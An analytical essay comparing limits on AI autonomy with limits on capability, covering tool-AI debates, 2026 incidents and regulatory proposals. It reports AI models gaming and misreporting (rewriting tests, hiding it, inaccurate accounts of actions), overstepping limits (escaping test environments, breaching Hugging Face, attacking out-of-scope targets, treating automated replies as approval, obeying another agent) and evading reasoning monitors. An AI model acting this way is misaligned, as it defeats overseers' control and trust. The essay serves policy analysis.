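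A critic commenting on the post objected that a tool does a limited task and then stops, so a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would be disobeying if it became an agent that never stops. A defender of Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" does not prevent the suggested plan from turning the tool into an agent. The reply seems right about Karnofsky's kind of tool, which has finished its work once it displays a plan. The critic's objection is stronger for narrow tasks. Google Maps cannot suggest turning itself into an agent, because it searches only through routes.

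Armstrong's title is stronger than his argument requires. A program that ranks plans doesn't have to care whether anyone follows them, and without such a preference it has no reason to hide anything. But it could still recommend that it be given autonomy. Suppose the staff ask a forecasting system without goals about two plans. It estimates a 70% chance of meeting the delivery targets if managers approve each booking, and a 95% chance if the system makes the bookings itself. Both estimates may be honest and correct. If the staff care only about the targets, they will give the system control of the bookings.

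The company can guard against this by excluding plans that expand the system's role, or by counting the loss of control against a plan when comparing options. This works for plans that explicitly give the system more autonomy. It is harder to exclude a gradual increase in how often staff defer to the system, because this can happen without being part of any plan. The defenses therefore depend on the company continuing to value control even when it has had good results so far and has a strong commercial reason to give control up.

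### Training may produce goals that nobody intended

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers could keep a highly capable AI a tool even if they wanted to. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence, they argue that AIs are "grown, not crafted". Training favors whatever gets good results, and developers can't simply specify the character of the resulting system. They also argue that as training makes AIs more effective, it tends to make them more driven and more like agents.

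In the shipping company example, a system that gives up at the first closed port will complete fewer difficult deliveries than one that looks for another way. Training on difficult deliveries therefore favors persistence and finding ways around obstacles. The system can then behave as if it had a goal even if nobody programmed one, and it may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests, and that users reported it sometimes hid this. They also cite OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Finally, they point to METR's measurements of how long a task AIs can complete, arguing that longer tasks require more initiative.

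The example of o1 suggests that it may be hard to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without the risks. Its main benefit was better answers, which don't require freedom to act, but when it was able to act, it also did something its testers hadn't asked for.

The examples don't show that every capable system will develop its own goals. A model can write a novel with careful foreshadowing, which takes a kind of long-range planning, without trying to achieve anything beyond the text. In many products, a model's persistence comes partly from a surrounding program that repeatedly prompts it to plan, act and check its work. People disagree about how "tool-like" a model is partly because nobody has a good test for it, so both sides can cite the same behavior as evidence.

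Bengio and colleagues would answer that the problem comes from rewarding systems for success in the world, and they propose rewarding only accurate predictions instead. This is a good reply to the argument about training if accurate prediction can produce a superintelligence. If developers can build one only by rewarding systems for completing hard tasks, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that tools will be difficult to build.

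### Other people can make a tool into an agent

A developer might build a safe tool and then lose control over how people use it. As with Scientist AI, anyone with access could ask it how to achieve a goal and connect its answers to a program that acts on them.

The developer can keep the model on its own computers, screen what users ask and cut off accounts that break the rules. A predictor with no practice at acting might also make a clumsy agent at first. These obstacles make it harder for an ordinary customer to turn the model into an agent, but they do little against someone who has stolen a copy, and they don't apply if the developer has published the model. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon match the systems that caused its security incident in July 2026. If superintelligent models spread in the same way, keeping them as tools would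 require everyone who had one to cooperate.

### Misuse

The safety of an approval requirement depends on the good intentions of the person giving approval. A thief who takes over a manager's account at the shipping company can approve whatever the system proposes, even if the requirement works as designed.

AISI's tests show how useful such a system could be to an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the institute asked OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

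A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that AISI tested with the cyber safeguards disabled. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

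These models worked through the network without human help. Restricting a system to giving advice would make this kind of misuse harder, because the attacker would have to carry out each step, which takes more time and skill. The restriction does almost nothing against a campaign of deceptive messages, where the text itself does the harm. A lack of goals doesn't prevent misuse either, because a predictor without goals can be just as accurate when used for a bad purpose as for a good one. The most direct protection is to limit who can use the system and which questions it will answer, whether or not it is autonomous.

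### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The objections so far mostly assume that a system stays within the limits people set. In 2026, several capable systems did not.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have and tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around these controls and communicated with one another without authorization. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed".

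The agents don't seem to have been hostile to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. Their efforts did not improve their scores. Evidently, a system with no hostile aim can do serious harm by pursuing an ordinary assignment too far.

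Some agents recognized the activity as unethical and refused to take part. One stopped because it thought an action was unauthorized, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline.

Human supervision also failed. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several warnings. The agents gained control of Hugging Face machines on July 11, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until July 20. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitor was running on these tests.

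In September, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on a system to report its own actions.

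That same month, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally attacked such targets after AISI made the scope clearer in the instructions.

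Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An approval requirement provides little protection if the system accepts approval from anyone, or from a program. This matters more as users turn on automatic approval.

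### How much the 2026 cases show

These rates do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. In separate real tests in July, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained episode involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

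By contrast, OpenAI reports in its safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because AISI designed its simulations around the kind of failure that earlier incidents had revealed. OpenAI also cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

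Ordinary safeguards seem to help a lot. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise its surroundings on the July test, and found that the instructions and software used for ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. But some risk remains when a company runs huge numbers of agents. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mainly when researchers told them to try. A superintelligence might do this better and without being told to.

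The cases are strong evidence against relying on permissions alone. In AISI's simulations and in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, the systems did not reliably keep to the scope they had been given. In July, the agents also found ways through technical limits. That weakens the case for withholding the means of acting, at least when a system can run code on a networked computer. A system that can only return text to a person has far fewer ways to get around such limits.

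They are much weaker evidence about systems without goals, because developers trained all these models to complete tasks and then ran them as agents with tools. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes models of this kind as built to plan and carry out work in many steps. A predictor that learned only to give accurate probabilities might behave quite differently, but nobody has built one capable enough to test this.

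The cases give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares' account of training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the July model, and that training then reinforced the behavior. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but it didn't reliably stay within its authority. OpenAI's remedy is to reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. If that works, a model can be persistent without overreaching, and a capable agent could be much safer than these were.

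### Which dangers each kind of limit addresses

A system may be non-autonomous because it lacks permission to act, the means to act, or goals. Each column of the table covers a system that lacks only the one named in the column's heading.

| Danger | No permission | No means of acting | No goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes a harmful action by itself | Reduces, if the system respects the approvals or can't get around them | Removes, as long as its isolation holds | Reduces, because it can still make mistakes when it runs unattended |
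| It tries to escape its limits | Leaves | Reduces, because it has less to work with | Removes, unless somebody builds an agent around it |
| It manipulates the people it advises | Leaves | Leaves | Removes deliberate manipulation but leaves convincing mistakes |
| People adopt a harmful plan that they can't check | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces, because any flaws are honest mistakes |
| Somebody turns it into a free agent | Leaves, because this may take only a change of settings | Reduces, because that person must connect it to tools and accounts | Reduces slightly, because a user can supply the goal |
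| Somebody uses it to do harm | Leaves, if that person gives the approvals | Reduces, because that person must carry out its advice | Leaves |

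## Should rules limit autonomy, capability or both together?

Suppose a government decides to set the shipping company's precautions itself. It could ban running such a system without human supervision, or ban building a system that capable. It could also allow autonomy or high capability, but not both in the same system.

### Limiting autonomy

A limit on autonomy applies at the point where a system would do harm, and it keeps most of the system's usefulness. A program that designs a new drug is still valuable if doctors decide whether to test it. Regulators also don't have to determine how intelligent the program is.

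Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues at Hugging Face argue for limiting autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They grade agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches, picks tools or decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and her colleagues considered how each level affects values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control.

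In 1980, American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People checked the report against other warning systems and realized it was wrong. A computer with the authority to retaliate might have started a war.

This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, but it doesn't show where a ban should begin. Programmers already let agents write and run code, usually inside restricted environments, so what a ban covered would depend on what counts as a limit set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues also compare types of risk without measuring them, so they can't show that the top level is much riskier than the one below it.

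Feng and colleagues, who grade autonomy by the user's role, propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The developer would submit an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays within a certain level. An independent body would assess the case and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

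An inspector could check a certificate against the agent's settings and its log of past actions, and a bank could refuse payments from agents without a certificate. But the shipping company could buy a certified agent and then switch off the approvals or connect it to new accounts, so the certificate would have to cover the company's setup as well as the developer's product. The company would presumably need a new certificate after each major change, so it could need many.

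The European Union's AI Act puts a looser version of this approach into law. Its definition of an AI system includes being designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which helps determine what the Act covers but doesn't limit how autonomous a system can be. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limitations, override their output and stop them. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. One exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

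The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also has a rule closer to a capability threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. A superintelligence that only gave advice would probably fall under this rule, even if nobody used it for anything on the high-risk list.

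### Limiting the combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which are much safer apart. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines "AGI" as *autonomous* general intelligence and wants to prevent systems that are high in all three. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at one task but doesn't act on its own, while a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre argues that tools without all three properties could provide most of the benefits people want from AI.

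He would require developers to report their computing use, and would cap it at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running one. Safety requirements would be stricter for systems with more of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful.

Computing power is an attractive target for rules because advanced chips come from very few manufacturers and large data centers are hard to hide. Aguirre also suggests building controls into the chips. But a fixed cap on computing limits capability less as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, a model trained at the cap in three years will match one that would need eight times the cap today.

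Strict liability would give a company a reason to ask whether it should build a system at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If a careful company's agent caused $1 billion of damage, the company would owe nothing under Amodei's rule and the full billion under Aguirre's strict liability. Amodei wants regulation as well because he doubts that liability alone can ensure safety. He seems right, since a company can't pay for damage far beyond its assets, and nobody can sue after a large enough catastrophe.

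Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also wants to avoid the combination. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes advanced AI that works on particular problems within limits, not an unbounded system with high autonomy. One of his examples is a medical superintelligence that would diagnose disease better than doctors. This would be closer to AlphaFold than to a general superintelligence. But Suleyman hasn't rejected general systems. He wrote in November 2026 that he wanted "safe, contained, and aligned AGI".

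A rule that limits only the combination of Aguirre's three properties would let a developer legally sell a superintelligent adviser, which already has two of them. A customer could then add the third, autonomy. Aguirre's computing caps partly solve this problem because they apply however people use the model. His proposal therefore relies on a limit on capability at the highest level.

### Limiting capability

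On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is the strongest reason to limit capability as well as autonomy, because a right to refuse a system's plans protects people less if nobody can understand those plans.

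OpenAI proposed that the limits should rise as safety techniques improve and people's own capabilities grow, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold should focus on "monitorability", meaning how well people can monitor what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

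OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised the possibility of a different limit, a cap on how fast capability grows each year. It also proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems. OpenAI's 2026 proposal limits the level of capability instead, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

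### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI wants the thresholds to rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had made the case for this eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

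log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The log-perplexity is 0.77. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores mean better predictions.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The table converts them into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct token.

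| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which prediction score. This unpredictability is a reason to stop and check before moving to the next range of scores, but it also means that regulators couldn't use the score to tell which dangers a limit would prevent.

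He proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

### Problems with the measure

Perplexity misses much of the progress that developers make after a model's initial training. Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering the score. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 at GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Developers who reached a new limit could likewise keep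 improving their models after initial training.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Model A divides a passage into 25 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.8, for a total of 20. Model B divides it into 20 tokens with an average of 0.9, for a total of 18. Model B predicted the passage better, although its average per token is worse. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

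Microsoft has shown that models from different companies can be compared. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and got 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies divided text into tokens in the same way. However, most outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the data are private. Publishing the data would let a developer train on them to inflate its score, so an independent body would probably have to keep a secret test.

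Perplexity doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token, although people were far better at most other mental work. A limit set relative to people would need other tests as well, and OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside them.

Even so, the measure has some support outside the company. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits on development. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than measuring only the amount of computing used, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. Perplexity can reflect those efficiency gains, which Aguirre's caps would miss.

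### Making progress depend on safety

Anthropic also proposed limits on November 30, a few hours before OpenAI. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow capability growth so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He therefore wants developers to meet conditions as their models improve, without a fixed ceiling on intelligence.

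His proposed law would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Regulators could also block the training or use of a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

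The waiting period would limit the speed of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. If each model had to wait 60 to 90 days before working on its successor, there could be at most about four to six generations a year, however fast the models worked. The wait would give people time to study each model, but it wouldn't limit how much more capable each generation could be than the last. The rule also restricts what developers may do with a capable model, so it is partly a limit on autonomy in AI research.

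Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

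Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. This is a fair objection to voluntary limits in general, and a reason to want the independent evaluators Amodei proposes, as long as they have enough access to check the company's account.

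Other critics want a complete ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar argues that lawmakers must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". As quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei opposes even a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, the potential benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason applies only to a pause that those states don't join. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since his answer would show how much his opposition depends on the other two reasons.

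### Which limits can outsiders check?

An inspector can read an agent's settings to find out whether it needs approval, which is much easier than deciding whether it is superintelligent. But there may be millions of agents, and their operators can change the settings after the inspection.

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so inspectors would have far fewer places to visit. They could also track a model's perplexity during training and require the developer to stop when the score reached the limit. Interpreting the score would be harder, particularly if the developer then improves the model through reinforcement learning.

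A rule against the combination needs both kinds of inspection. It also needs three thresholds, and a company could design a system to fall just below one of them. For example, the company might call the system a specialist even though its specialty covered most office work.

### Why a limit on autonomy is easier to lift

A limit on autonomy usually lies outside the model, so a customer can lift it by changing a setting or building an agent around the model. This may take an afternoon, because the model can already do the work.

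A limit on capability restricts which models developers build. Exceeding it usually requires training a better model, which takes data, expertise, a large amount of computing and often months of work. A thief can steal a powerful model and remove its approval requirements, so a limit that keeps developers from building the model also prevents that risk.

The difference is greatest once a developer publishes a model, because anyone with a copy can then remove the limit on autonomy. Suppose 10,000 organizations have copies and each independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping the limit for a year. The chance that they all keep it is less than 1 in 20,000. Now suppose only ten companies can train a model above a capability limit, and each independently has a 99% chance of complying. The chance that they all comply is about 90%, so the capability limit is far more likely to hold even though each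 company is less reliable.

Limits on capability can still fail gradually. More efficient methods let smaller companies train powerful models, and better surrounding software can get more out of an existing one, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzles showed. A violation may also be permanent, because regulators can't recall every copy of a superintelligent model once somebody publishes it. An operator that still controls its model, by contrast, can restore the approvals.

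People can easily lift a limit on autonomy, which is sometimes useful. If a hospital finds that an approval rule causes dangerous delays, it can change the rule the same day. But a society that has set its capability limit too low may have to wait months for a better model.

### What people would give up

The benefit lost to each limit depends on the work. Human review barely slows a drug trial, so a superintelligent adviser that needed approval would be nearly as useful there as one that didn't. Patients could lose much more from a limit on capability if only a system above the limit could have discovered the drug.

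In cyberdefense, a less capable program that blocks an attack within a second may be more useful than a superhuman one that waits for a manager's approval. A strict limit on autonomy would rule out that fast response, while a limit on capability might still allow a program that is good enough. Aguirre's approach would allow a narrow autonomous defense program as well as a powerful drug-research adviser within the computing caps. It would rule out systems that could do almost any job better than a person and without supervision, which companies have the strongest commercial reason to build.
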